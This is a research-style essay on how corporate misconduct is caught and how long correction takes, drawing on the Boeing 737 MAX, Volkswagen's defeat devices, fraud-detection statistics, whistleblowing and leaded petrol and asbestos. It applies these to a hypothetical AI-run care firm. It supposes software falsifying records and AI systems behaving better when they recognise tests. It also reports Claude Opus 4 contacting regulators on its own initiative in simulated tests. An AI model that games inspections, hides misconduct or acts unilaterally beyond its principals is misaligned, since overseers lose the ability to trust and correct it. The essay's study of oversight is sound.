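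The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. In 2011 Airbus was winning orders with a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing decided it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737 instead. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. The pilot's control column also lost some of the smooth resistance that FAA rules require.

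Boeing's engineers considered small metal vanes on the wings but chose software instead, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on that sensor alone will act on false data just as often. If the software acted only when two independent sensors agreed, it would act on false data only if both failed on the same flight, about once in 10 billion flights.

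In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS also work at low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move further to have the same effect. The maximum stabilizer movement in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and MCAS could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told the committee's staff that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

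### What the FAA and pilots did not know

Airlines that already flew older 737s wanted their pilots to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized representative agreed. In March 2016, hours after its managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

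Boeing also did not share a worrying test result with the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorized representatives knew of the result. In 2015 and 2016, representatives also asked colleagues about faulty sensor readings and repeated activations. The representatives reported none of this to the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

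Boeing answered that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had described it as new. That seems to be true, but the FAA still didn't understand the system. FAA experts joined NASA and nine other aviation authorities (listed in Bellamy 2019) in an international review, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that information about MCAS had reached separate groups at the FAA in fragments. The reviewers believed that with the full details, FAA engineers would probably have demanded a formal study of this new use of the stabilizer, and that the study would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls.

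Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the reviewers also found too few FAA specialists on the project and signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced such pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

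### Two crashes in five months

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times, and it crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

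That December, an FAA risk assessment estimated that the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let airlines keep flying it while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure and killed 157 people, bringing the total to 346. China, the EU and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on March 13. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

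### Why airlines and Airbus did not correct it

Airlines know far more about what they are buying than a family choosing a home care agency does, and a crash can ruin them. But they could not inspect the MCAS software, and the manual Boeing gave their pilots didn't mention it. Like passengers, they relied on the FAA's certificate. Airlines' influence on the design sometimes made the problem worse, because they wanted cheap training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS.

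Airlines also found it difficult to leave Boeing, because only Boeing and Airbus sold large numbers of airliners of this size. In early 2019 Boeing had about 4,600 unfilled orders for the MAX, more than seven years' production at its rate of 52 aircraft a month. Airbus had a long waiting list too, so an airline that cancelled might wait years for a replacement. In June 2019, while the MAX was still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200. Airlines cancelled hundreds of MAX orders in 2020, but by then the pandemic had reduced demand for flights.

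Airbus had a strong motive to expose a flaw in the MAX, but it couldn't see the software either. Before the crashes, competition from Airbus mainly made Boeing hurry. The MAX programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the planned testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. Investors didn't object, and Boeing's shares reached a record on March 1, 2019, four months after the first crash and nine days before the second.

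The crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Avoiding that loss would have justified spending more on MCAS, but Boeing's managers evidently did not expect the loss. Market discipline can work only against dangers that a firm's decision-makers know about and take seriously.

### Punishment and reform

Before the crashes, the FAA's penalties had been small. In 2015 the FAA settled 13 investigations of Boeing for $12 million, plus up to $24 million if Boeing broke its promises. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the period when most of the violations occurred.

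In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed to drop the charge after three years if it met certain conditions. The $2.5 billion settlement included a criminal fine of only $244 million, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines. In 2024 prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In 2025 the Justice Department instead made a $1.1 billion deal to end the case. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he wrote that he did not think this served the public interest. A jury had already acquitted the only individual prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot.

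Congress changed the rules faster, passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act gave the FAA a say in who became a representative and made it illegal for a company to interfere with one. It also required manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. Under the same law, the FAA appointed experts to examine Boeing's safety culture, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*. The experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against representatives through their pay.

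Seven weeks earlier, a panel covering an unused exit had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel so that others could repair some rivets, then put it back without the four bolts that should have secured it. Investigators found no record of the removal.

This accident complicates the case against delegation. The FAA had taken over final approval of every new 737 MAX in 2019, so the agency itself had passed this aircraft as safe to fly. Taking the final check away from Boeing didn't help, because the cabin lining hid the missing bolts and the record that might have revealed the fault did not exist.

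After the accident, the FAA limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. By the summer of 2026 it had raised the limit to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weekly in approving finished aircraft. The FAA (2026) said the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings, and in July it returned approval of all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft to Boeing.

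Comparing alternate weeks was a sensible experiment, and other regulators could copy it. But the results would still agree if both sets of inspectors missed the same hidden fault. Airways noted that the decision also covers only individual aircraft as they leave the factory, not the approval of new designs. The FAA has extended delegation to some testing of people who need aviation licences, according to NBAA (2025).

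### Volkswagen's clean cars in the laboratory

In the US emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds and hardly moves the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software tracked the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the test, the software ran the pollution controls fully. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. US law calls such software a defeat device and bans it.

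Volkswagen sold almost 600,000 of these cars in the US from 2008 to 2015, and about 11 million worldwide. Buyers had little reason to complain, since running the emissions controls fully would have meant more wear on the exhaust filter or more frequent refills of cleaning fluid. In 2008 an American car magazine named one model its Green Car of the Year.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, set out to show Europeans that diesel cars could meet strict American emissions limits. It paid a team at West Virginia University about $70,000 to test three cars on the road with measuring equipment in the boot. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed when a California regulator tested them in its laboratory.

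The team published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and that December it recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. It told regulators that the update would reduce emissions, but the update also made the software better at telling a test from ordinary driving. California's engineers tested the cars again and still found too much pollution. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored his managers' instructions and told regulators that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted this two weeks later.

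After 16 months of questions had failed, Volkswagen talked because regulators had the power to stop its sales. It later pleaded guilty to US criminal charges, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

Rivals didn't expose Volkswagen, although their engineers were well placed to wonder how its cars passed emissions tests. Some had reasons to keep quiet. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement.

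### Doing the check and recognizing the check

Like Boeing, Volkswagen took part in checking itself, running most of its own certification tests as US rules allow. An honest outsider who repeated the official test would have got the same passing result, whereas an independent engineer with Boeing's full MCAS design documents would probably have seen the danger.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Volkswagen diesels |
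|---|---|---|
| How the product passed | Boeing's staff did much of the checking, and the FAA lacked key facts | The software recognized the test |
| Check that might have caught it | Independent engineers with the full design | Measurements on ordinary roads |
| What exposed it | Two crashes | A university's road test |
| Time on sale before exposure | 17 months to the first crash | About seven years |
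| Main victims | Passengers and crew | Anyone who breathed the exhaust |

Part of the difference in timing comes from the type of harm. Everyone could see that a MAX had crashed. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from Volkswagen's US cars would cause about 60 early deaths in the country, but no doctor could have identified those patients. The extra falls at Wrenfield would be similarly hard to attribute.

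### Companies that certify themselves

Wrenfield's software fills in the assessments Medicare relies on, much as Boeing's representatives did checks for the FAA. If the software also lengthened visits before each inspection, Wrenfield would resemble Volkswagen too.

Some of Boeing's representatives noticed the danger, but their questions stayed inside the company. This could be easier to fix with AI checkers, because a regulator could require the software to send every safety concern directly to the government. However, a company that chooses its own checker could try several versions and keep the one that reports the fewest problems, without having to threaten anybody. A checker built on the same model as the system it checks would also be prone to making the same mistakes. The regulator would therefore have to choose the checker, or at least test it with planted faults.

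Frequent updates can also make it harder for regulators to assess a whole system. The FAA assessed the MAX as a change to an existing aircraft, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that a process focused on what has changed can miss effects on the whole aircraft. Boeing had modified the 737 a dozen times in 50 years, but an AI-run organization might modify its software every week. If each update counted as minor, a regulator might never examine the combined result of a hundred of them.

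Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect tests, but an AI system might learn to behave better under inspection simply because good results earn it a higher score. Researchers can study this possibility in experiments with AI agents. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use, though not as well as people could.

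The best defence is probably to measure ordinary conduct with equipment the company doesn't control. For Wrenfield, random calls to patients' families would be as cheap as the road test was. An AI-run organization whose few customers are other AI-run organizations would be harder to check, because researchers can't simply rent its product for a week.

### How far the two cases count against delegation

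Like the accounting frauds, these two cases can't show how often such checks fail. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and most of those aircraft have flown safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated only Boeing's programme. The FAA had fewer specialists than Boeing and knew less about the design, and nobody knows whether it would have caught the MCAS fault if it had done all the work itself.

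The good safety record is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. US airline deaths per passenger fell by 95% over the two decades to 2018, but the FAA fully introduced its current form of delegation only in 2009, so it had approved most of the aircraft in that record under earlier arrangements. Regulators grounded two Boeing models developed under the current programme, the MAX and the 787, the latter because of battery fires in 2013.

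Two models are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Boeing's management may have mattered more than the FAA's rules. Better evidence would come from randomly changing who chooses and pays the checkers and comparing their reports with independent measurements. Researchers have done this with pollution auditors in India.

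## How much corporate misconduct is caught, and by whom

Case histories cover only companies that were caught, so to estimate the detection rate, researchers need a group of companies that outsiders suddenly examined much more closely than usual. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, created such a group.

### What Andersen's former clients revealed

Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies in 2001. When it collapsed, its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to fear taking on another Enron. Short sellers and journalists also knew which companies to check for the next scandal. Economists later compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting misconduct that had started by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. This misconduct began before anyone expected the extra scrutiny, so the scrutiny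 couldn't have deterred it.

The estimate rests on a basic rule of probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud).

The share of companies that commit fraud equals the share caught, which is public knowledge, divided by the detection rate. To estimate the detection rate, suppose Andersen's former clients had committed fraud as often as other companies, and the extra scrutiny they received exposed all of it. If fraud then came to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and 2% of the other companies, another 4% of the other companies must have been hiding it. Their detection rate would be 2/6, or one in three.

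An estimated one-third of accounting misconduct, the kind a new auditor is most likely to find, was caught (0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45). In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light. These cases are strictly allegations, because the companies settled the lawsuits before a court could rule on them. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33 suggests that about one in ten large US companies was misleading its investors in any given year.

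Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of misconduct covering 1998 to 2000. From 2004 to 2006, after the attention had faded, frauds came to light at similar rates in both groups. If the extra scrutiny had only exposed frauds early, the former Andersen clients should have had fewer left to find by then. But the estimated detection rate is sensitive to the assumption that both groups were equally prone to fraud. If Andersen's clients had committed one and a half times as much fraud as other companies, the true detection rate would be 0.5, and about 7% of companies would have been committing fraud.

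The assumption that the new auditors and everyone else found every fraud is less plausible. If they found 80% of frauds, the detection rate at other companies falls to 26% and the share of companies committing fraud rises to 13%. Those other companies also faced more suspicion than usual after Enron, which suggests that the normal detection rate is even lower.

The true detection rate could also be higher. A nervous new auditor might insist on correcting accounts that were aggressive but defensible, and every such correction raises the estimate of undetected misconduct at other companies. The 10% figure also applies the detection ratio for accounting misconduct to all securities fraud, including offences such as concealing a price-fixing deal. The ratio for securities fraud itself was 0.47, which would put the share of companies committing it at about 7%, but that ratio comes from only 63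 cases.

Other methods give very different estimates. One statistical model of how chief executives manipulate accounts implies a detection rate of 6%. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) compared 585 federal enforcement actions with 1,455 cases in which companies corrected their published accounts. That gives a rate of 40%, or 80% if half the corrections were innocent, and Karpoff, Lee and Martin called these estimates very rough. The comparison leaves out frauds that stay hidden, because a company that corrects its accounts has already revealed the problem. The Andersen estimate is better because it is meant to include hidden frauds.

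None of these figures covers the quality of home care, which auditors don't examine. The closest figure is that home health agencies left 55% of serious falls out of their records.

### Who finds the large frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 64 cases, the company's own management or board did. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

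| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Share analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Customers or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
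| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Customers and competitors exposed very few of these frauds, although the economic case for markets relies mainly on them. This is partly because the frauds misled investors, and customers may be happy with a product even if the company that makes it falsifies its profits. But shareholders exposed no more of the frauds, even though they were the victims.

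People quote different shares from this research partly because the figures cover different sets of cases. The percentages above leave out frauds that companies revealed themselves. Employees exposed 17% of the remaining cases but 12% of all 216. NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007) summarizes an earlier version with 230 cases, of which the SEC exposed under 6%.

The figure for short sellers depends most on method. Short sellers seldom announce themselves, and the news articles credited them with only five cases. Dyck and colleagues added 17 more in which bets against the company had risen unusually high in the three months before the news broke. Some of those short sellers may have tipped off a journalist or an analyst, but others may have just guessed what was coming.

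Even in a famous case, it can be debatable who uncovered the fraud. Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with uncovering Enron, rather than Sherron Watkins, because they were looking for whoever started the chain of events.

### Why people speak up or keep quiet

Employees learn about fraud through their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to look for it. But reporting fraud often damages their careers. Among the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud also lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

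Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the government can receive 15–30% of the money the government recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care didn't have a higher share of frivolous lawsuits, so the rewards apparently didn't lead to many more false accusations. Wrenfield bills Medicare, so an aide who could prove that it had falsified its records might have a valuable case.

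Giving auditors more responsibility may also have improved detection. Their share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when new standards and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act increased their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the act's new whistleblower protections had any effect. These comparisons cover only a few years before and after very public scandals, and auditors may have become less vigilant again later.

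Employees matter even more in smaller frauds. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by an association of fraud examiners, covers 2,402 cases worldwide. Tips exposed 43% of them, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the cases. Customers supplied another 21% of the tips. Internal audits found 15% of the frauds, automated monitoring 3% and external audits 2%.

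In 90% of the survey's cases, someone stole or misused their own employer's assets, so the company was the victim and usually wanted to know. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which a company's leaders may not want anyone to report. The examiners also chose which of their cases to submit. The survey is therefore better evidence of how companies catch dishonest employees than of how others catch misconduct by the companies themselves.

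### Investors who profit from bad news

A company can't fire short sellers for exposing it, as it can employees. In *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, Karpoff and Lou (2010) studied a sample of companies that had misrepresented their accounts. They found that bets against the shares grew steadily over the 19 months before the misconduct became public, and grew most where it was severe. Heavier short selling was also associated with faster discovery and less inflated share prices while the fraud lasted.

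This is good evidence that short sellers recognize fraud early, but weaker evidence that they cause its discovery, because the frauds that attract them may also be the easiest for others to spot. Every company in the sample was eventually caught, so the sample can't show how many frauds short sellers miss.

Short sellers also take risks. They can be right about a company and still lose money while its share price keeps rising, as Wirecard's did, and companies often fight back. Among 266 companies that threatened short sellers, took action against them or accused them of breaking the law, the shares then trailed the market by about 2% a month for a year. The short sellers were apparently right about many of these companies, but anyone who joined them had to wait months for the price to fall.

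Some of the best-known short sellers have left the business. Jim Chanos, who bet against Enron, announced in 2023 that he was closing his hedge funds, and Hindenburg Research, which had published critical reports on dozens of companies, disbanded in January 2025. In 2024 US prosecutors charged another prominent short seller, Andrew Left, with fraud, alleging that he misled the public about his own trades. He pleaded not guilty. Short sellers can abuse their position, but prosecutions may discourage honest ones from publishing what they find.

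Even if short selling thrived, short sellers would ignore many AI-run organizations, because they can't bet against companies whose shares aren't traded. Wrenfield's shares are traded, but its short visits raise profits. A short seller who discovered the unrecorded falls would gain only if publishing them persuaded Medicare to stop paying or families to leave.

### When the share price punishes misconduct

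Investors can punish misconduct severely once it becomes public. In the 585 enforcement cases that Karpoff and colleagues studied, companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the news came out. For a company worth $1 billion, that is $380 million. About $93 million of this is the share price falling back to what honest accounts would have supported, and $33 million is expected fines and settlements. The researchers attributed the remaining $253 million to lost reputation, meaning customers, suppliers and lenders would now offer the company worse terms.

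The reputation loss here is whatever the other two items can't explain, so it would include, for instance, any loss from investors also learning that the managers were incompetent. But the total loss is large enough that legal penalties are clearly a small part of it.

Whether the loss from being caught is large enough to deter fraud depends on how often fraud is detected. When caught, a company lost each dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus another $3.08. If only a third of frauds come to light, the extra loss averages about $1.03 per dollar of inflation. A company that can profit from an inflated price, for example by selling new shares, might come close to breaking even. Its managers could do better if they collect their bonuses and leave before anyone finds out.

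American cases are hard to measure because the news arrives in pieces over several years. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem by studying Britain, where regulators at the time announced nothing until they had finished an investigation and set the penalty, so investors learned about the offence and the fine on the same day. Private lawsuits also rarely followed. After excluding cases where the news had leaked or something else might have moved the share price, they had 40 left.

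Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines, but they occurred only when the company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, such as people harmed by money laundering, the share price didn't react. In an earlier version of the paper, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) found that it rose slightly, if anything. The exact size of the difference between the two kinds of case is uncertain because there were only forty cases in total.

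The evidence from pollution cases is similar. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that American companies lost market value when news of a violation broke, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis with the original data and with newer data, and found no significant reputational penalty in either.

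These results fit the expectation that customers and investors rarely act on harm to third parties. Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that fines for harming third parties should be much larger than fines for harming customers. By their estimates, a £1 million fine for cheating customers would cost a company about £10 million in all, so a regulator would need to fine it about £10 million for harming third parties to make that equally expensive.

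The gap could matter more as AI-run firms grow. If these firms came to trade mostly with one another, as in the Production Web story, most people would be neither their customers nor their investors. Nearly all the harm the firms did to people would then fall on third parties, and firms appear to suffer almost no reputational penalty for that kind of harm.

### Companies with hardly anyone to report them

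An AI-run firm has few employees who could report misconduct. By a simple calculation, losing employee reports would seem to reduce detection only slightly. Employees exposed 26 of the 216 large frauds, so if nobody else had found those 26, a detection rate of 33% would have dropped to 29%. Some of them would surely have come to light another way, so the drop would have been even smaller.

However, that calculation probably understates employees' role in exposing fraud. A journalist who gets the credit may have had a secret tip from an insider, which Dyck and colleagues acknowledged they could not rule out. They also noted that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Software like Wrenfield's, though, can falsify records without human help.

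Companies with few people may also disclose less of their own misconduct. Most of the 64 frauds that management or the board revealed followed a change of managers or a financial crisis. A new chief executive has good reason to blame problems on the last one, but a new version of Wrenfield's planning system might just continue from the old version's records.

An aide at Wrenfield may see that a patient has fallen but not how the software recorded the fall. In a human-run agency, a billing clerk might have connected the fall with the record.

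AI systems could conceivably replace these witnesses. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted regulators and journalists on its own initiative in simulated tests. It did so when it had evidence of serious wrongdoing, the tools to send messages and an instruction to act boldly. Anthropic warned that such a model could act on misleading or incomplete information.

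Later that year, in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues tested a range of models on staged cases of misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally made reporting much more common. More complex tasks, additional tools and detailed workflows made it less common.

A business would normally give its software complex tasks and detailed workflows, so these results suggest that AI systems would report less misconduct at work than in a simple test. A model has no salary to lose and doesn't need a $35 million reward to report fraud, but its owner chooses its instructions. As with AI checkers, the owner could also test models on a hundred staged frauds and keep the one that reports least. Employers prefer loyal staff too, but they can't test each job applicant this way.

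False alarms would be a problem even with honest owners. Suppose AI systems run 10,000 companies, and 10% of them are committing fraud. If the systems report 80% of the guilty companies and wrongly report 5% of the honest ones, regulators will receive 800 correct reports and 450 false ones. Without records from outside the software, investigators would have little way to tell which were correct.

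## How long correction takes

A detection rate counts a fraud as caught whether it took ten weeks or ten years to expose. The people it harms in the meantime care a great deal about the difference. The correction lag, the time from the start of a harm to the point where the conduct stops, has four parts:

1. From the start of the harm to the first evidence of it.
2. From that evidence to public knowledge.
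3. From public knowledge to a decision to stop the conduct.
4. From the decision to the conduct actually stopping.

At Wrenfield, the harm starts when visits get shorter. A hospital doctor might see the first evidence, but the public would learn of the harm only when someone compared the company's records with hospital claims. Medicare would then have to demand longer visits, and Wrenfield would have to find enough aides to staff them.

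### Leaded petrol and asbestos

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects histories of hazards that governments were slow to control. Two of these histories give dates for every part of the lag.

| Part of the lag | Leaded petrol (US) | Asbestos (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to first evidence | 1923–1924: 1 year | 1880–1898: 18 years |
| Evidence to public knowledge | 1924–1966: 42 years | 1898–1930: 32 years |
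| Knowledge to a decision | 1966–1973: 7 years | 1930–1998: 68 years |
| Decision to the conduct stopping | 1973–1995: 22 years | 1998–1999: 1 year |
| Total | 72 years | 119 years |

Oil companies added lead to petrol to stop engines knocking. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect on busy streets. General Motors' chief chemist answered that the streets would probably be free of lead, though "no actual experimental data has been taken." By 1925 about a dozen workers who made the additive had died. A government committee studied 252 people for seven months, found no good grounds for a ban and asked for long-term public research. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next 40 years the companies selling the additive paid for all the studies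 of it.

Competitors couldn't warn customers about leaded petrol after 1936, when the Federal Trade Commission ordered them to stop criticizing it, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who was not paid by the additive's makers, published evidence that people carried far more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. He repeated it to a Senate committee the next year. The Environmental Protection Agency ordered a reduction in the lead in petrol in 1973 and won the resulting court case in 1976. By then General Motors also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruins catalytic converters. Counting the last 22 years in full overstates the delay, since lead use in petrol fell by 73% between 1975 and 1984.

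The longest delay was between the first evidence and public knowledge, rather than in deciding what to do. Newspapers covered the workers' deaths in 1924, but those deaths showed a danger inside factories. The industry could say that streets were different, and nobody independent had measured whether they were.

The longest delay in dealing with asbestos came after the government knew it was dangerous. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* begins with Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector who reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a doctor told an official inquiry about a patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked the patient's account. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, which protected the insurers but left the workers exposed to the dust. A British government study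 in 1930 found lung disease in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years.

Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but had prosecuted only two cases under them by 1968. The delay lasted 68 years, whether or not those controls count as the decision. If they do, the delay came between the decision and the end of the conduct.

Asbestos diseases usually take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time researchers had measured the damage from one level of dust, factories had become cleaner, and manufacturers could say that the figures were out of date. Testing that claim took a few more decades. An AI-run firm could use the same defence much more often. If Wrenfield updates its planning system every month, it can respond to any study of patients' falls by saying that it covers an old version.

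The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after most experts accepted that asbestos caused a deadly cancer, would have spared the country about 34,000 victims.

The agency was looking for warnings that proved right and that governments had neglected, so these cases are unusually slow. Needleman was also one of the scientists whose work the lead industry attacked. Most of the dates are on the public record, but they don't show how long a typical correction takes.

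### Frauds and lawsuits

Most known frauds end much sooner. In ACFE's survey, the median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. The median for false financial statements was 24 months. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and those by owners or executives 23 months, perhaps because people at the top can override controls. Wrenfield's planning system has an executive's powers, so 23 months is probably the better guide. Even 23 months may be too short, because the survey can't include frauds that nobody has found.

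Once a fraud against investors becomes public, lawyers file suit quickly. In a securities class action, shareholders sue together over losses they blame on misleading statements. Cornerstone Research's *Accounting Class Action Filings and Settlements* reports that in accounting cases filed in 2025, the first filing came a median of 25 days after the end of the period the lawsuit covers, which is usually when the bad news came out.

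Compensating investors takes far longer. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* gives a median of 3.5 years from filing to the settlement hearing for all cases settled in 2025, the second-longest figure in a decade. Accounting cases averaged 4.1 years. An accounting fraud that runs for 24 months might reach a settlement about six years after the first false entry. This estimate is rough because the fraud survey and the lawsuits cover different cases.

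The deception normally ends when the truth comes out, so a slow lawsuit delays the penalty more than the correction. But a penalty six years away won't deter a manager who plans to leave in three. The penalty may also be small. In the first half of 2026, the median settlement in fraud cases was 5.4% of a rough estimate of investors' losses, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026).

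### Corrections within hours

Markets can also react very fast. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) studied how the share prices of the four main contractors, all listed companies, moved that day. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, fell by almost 12%, while the others fell by about 2–3%. More than four months later, a presidential commission confirmed that a joint in one of Thiokol's boosters had failed.

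On August 1, 2012, one of the trading firm Knight Capital's eight servers began sending out a flood of unintended orders because the firm had not copied new software to it. Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, roughly four times its 2011 profit. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them, and the first attempt at a repair made the problem worse.

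Silicon Valley Bank announced on March 8, 2023 that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the morning after that.

In all three cases, people could see that something had gone wrong, there were few possible culprits, and those watching had their own money at stake. Thiokol's shareholders could sell, Knight was losing its own capital, and more than 90% of the bank's deposits were above the insured limit. Investors react more slowly to less dramatic news. UCLA Anderson Review's *Stocks don't react to news immediately because, well, we're human* describes research in which prices took days to reflect company announcements because investors have limited attention.

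The fast reactions to *Challenger* and Silicon Valley Bank also came long after the first warning signs. Engineers had seen damage to the boosters' seals since 1981, and the bank's published accounts had shown large losses on its bonds for months. Selling Thiokol's shares didn't fix the boosters, and the shuttle didn't fly again until September 1988. Knight was the only case in which less than an hour passed between the first harm and the end of the conduct that caused it.

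Wrenfield's patients fall one at a time in private homes, so the falls are hard to see, and its investors profit from the short visits. Volkswagen's extra pollution was just as hard to see, and it continued for about seven years.

### When the harm keeps growing

A long lag does more damage if the harm grows in the meantime. Suppose it starts at 1 unit a month and doubles every six months. After T months, the total is

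(6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.69. That comes to about 130 units after 24 months but only 26 after 12, so halving the lag prevents 80% of the harm. If the harm stayed at 1 unit a month, halving the lag would prevent only half of it.

| How the harm grows | Total after 12 months | Total after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1 unit a month | 12 | 24 |
| Doubles every six months | 26 | 130 |
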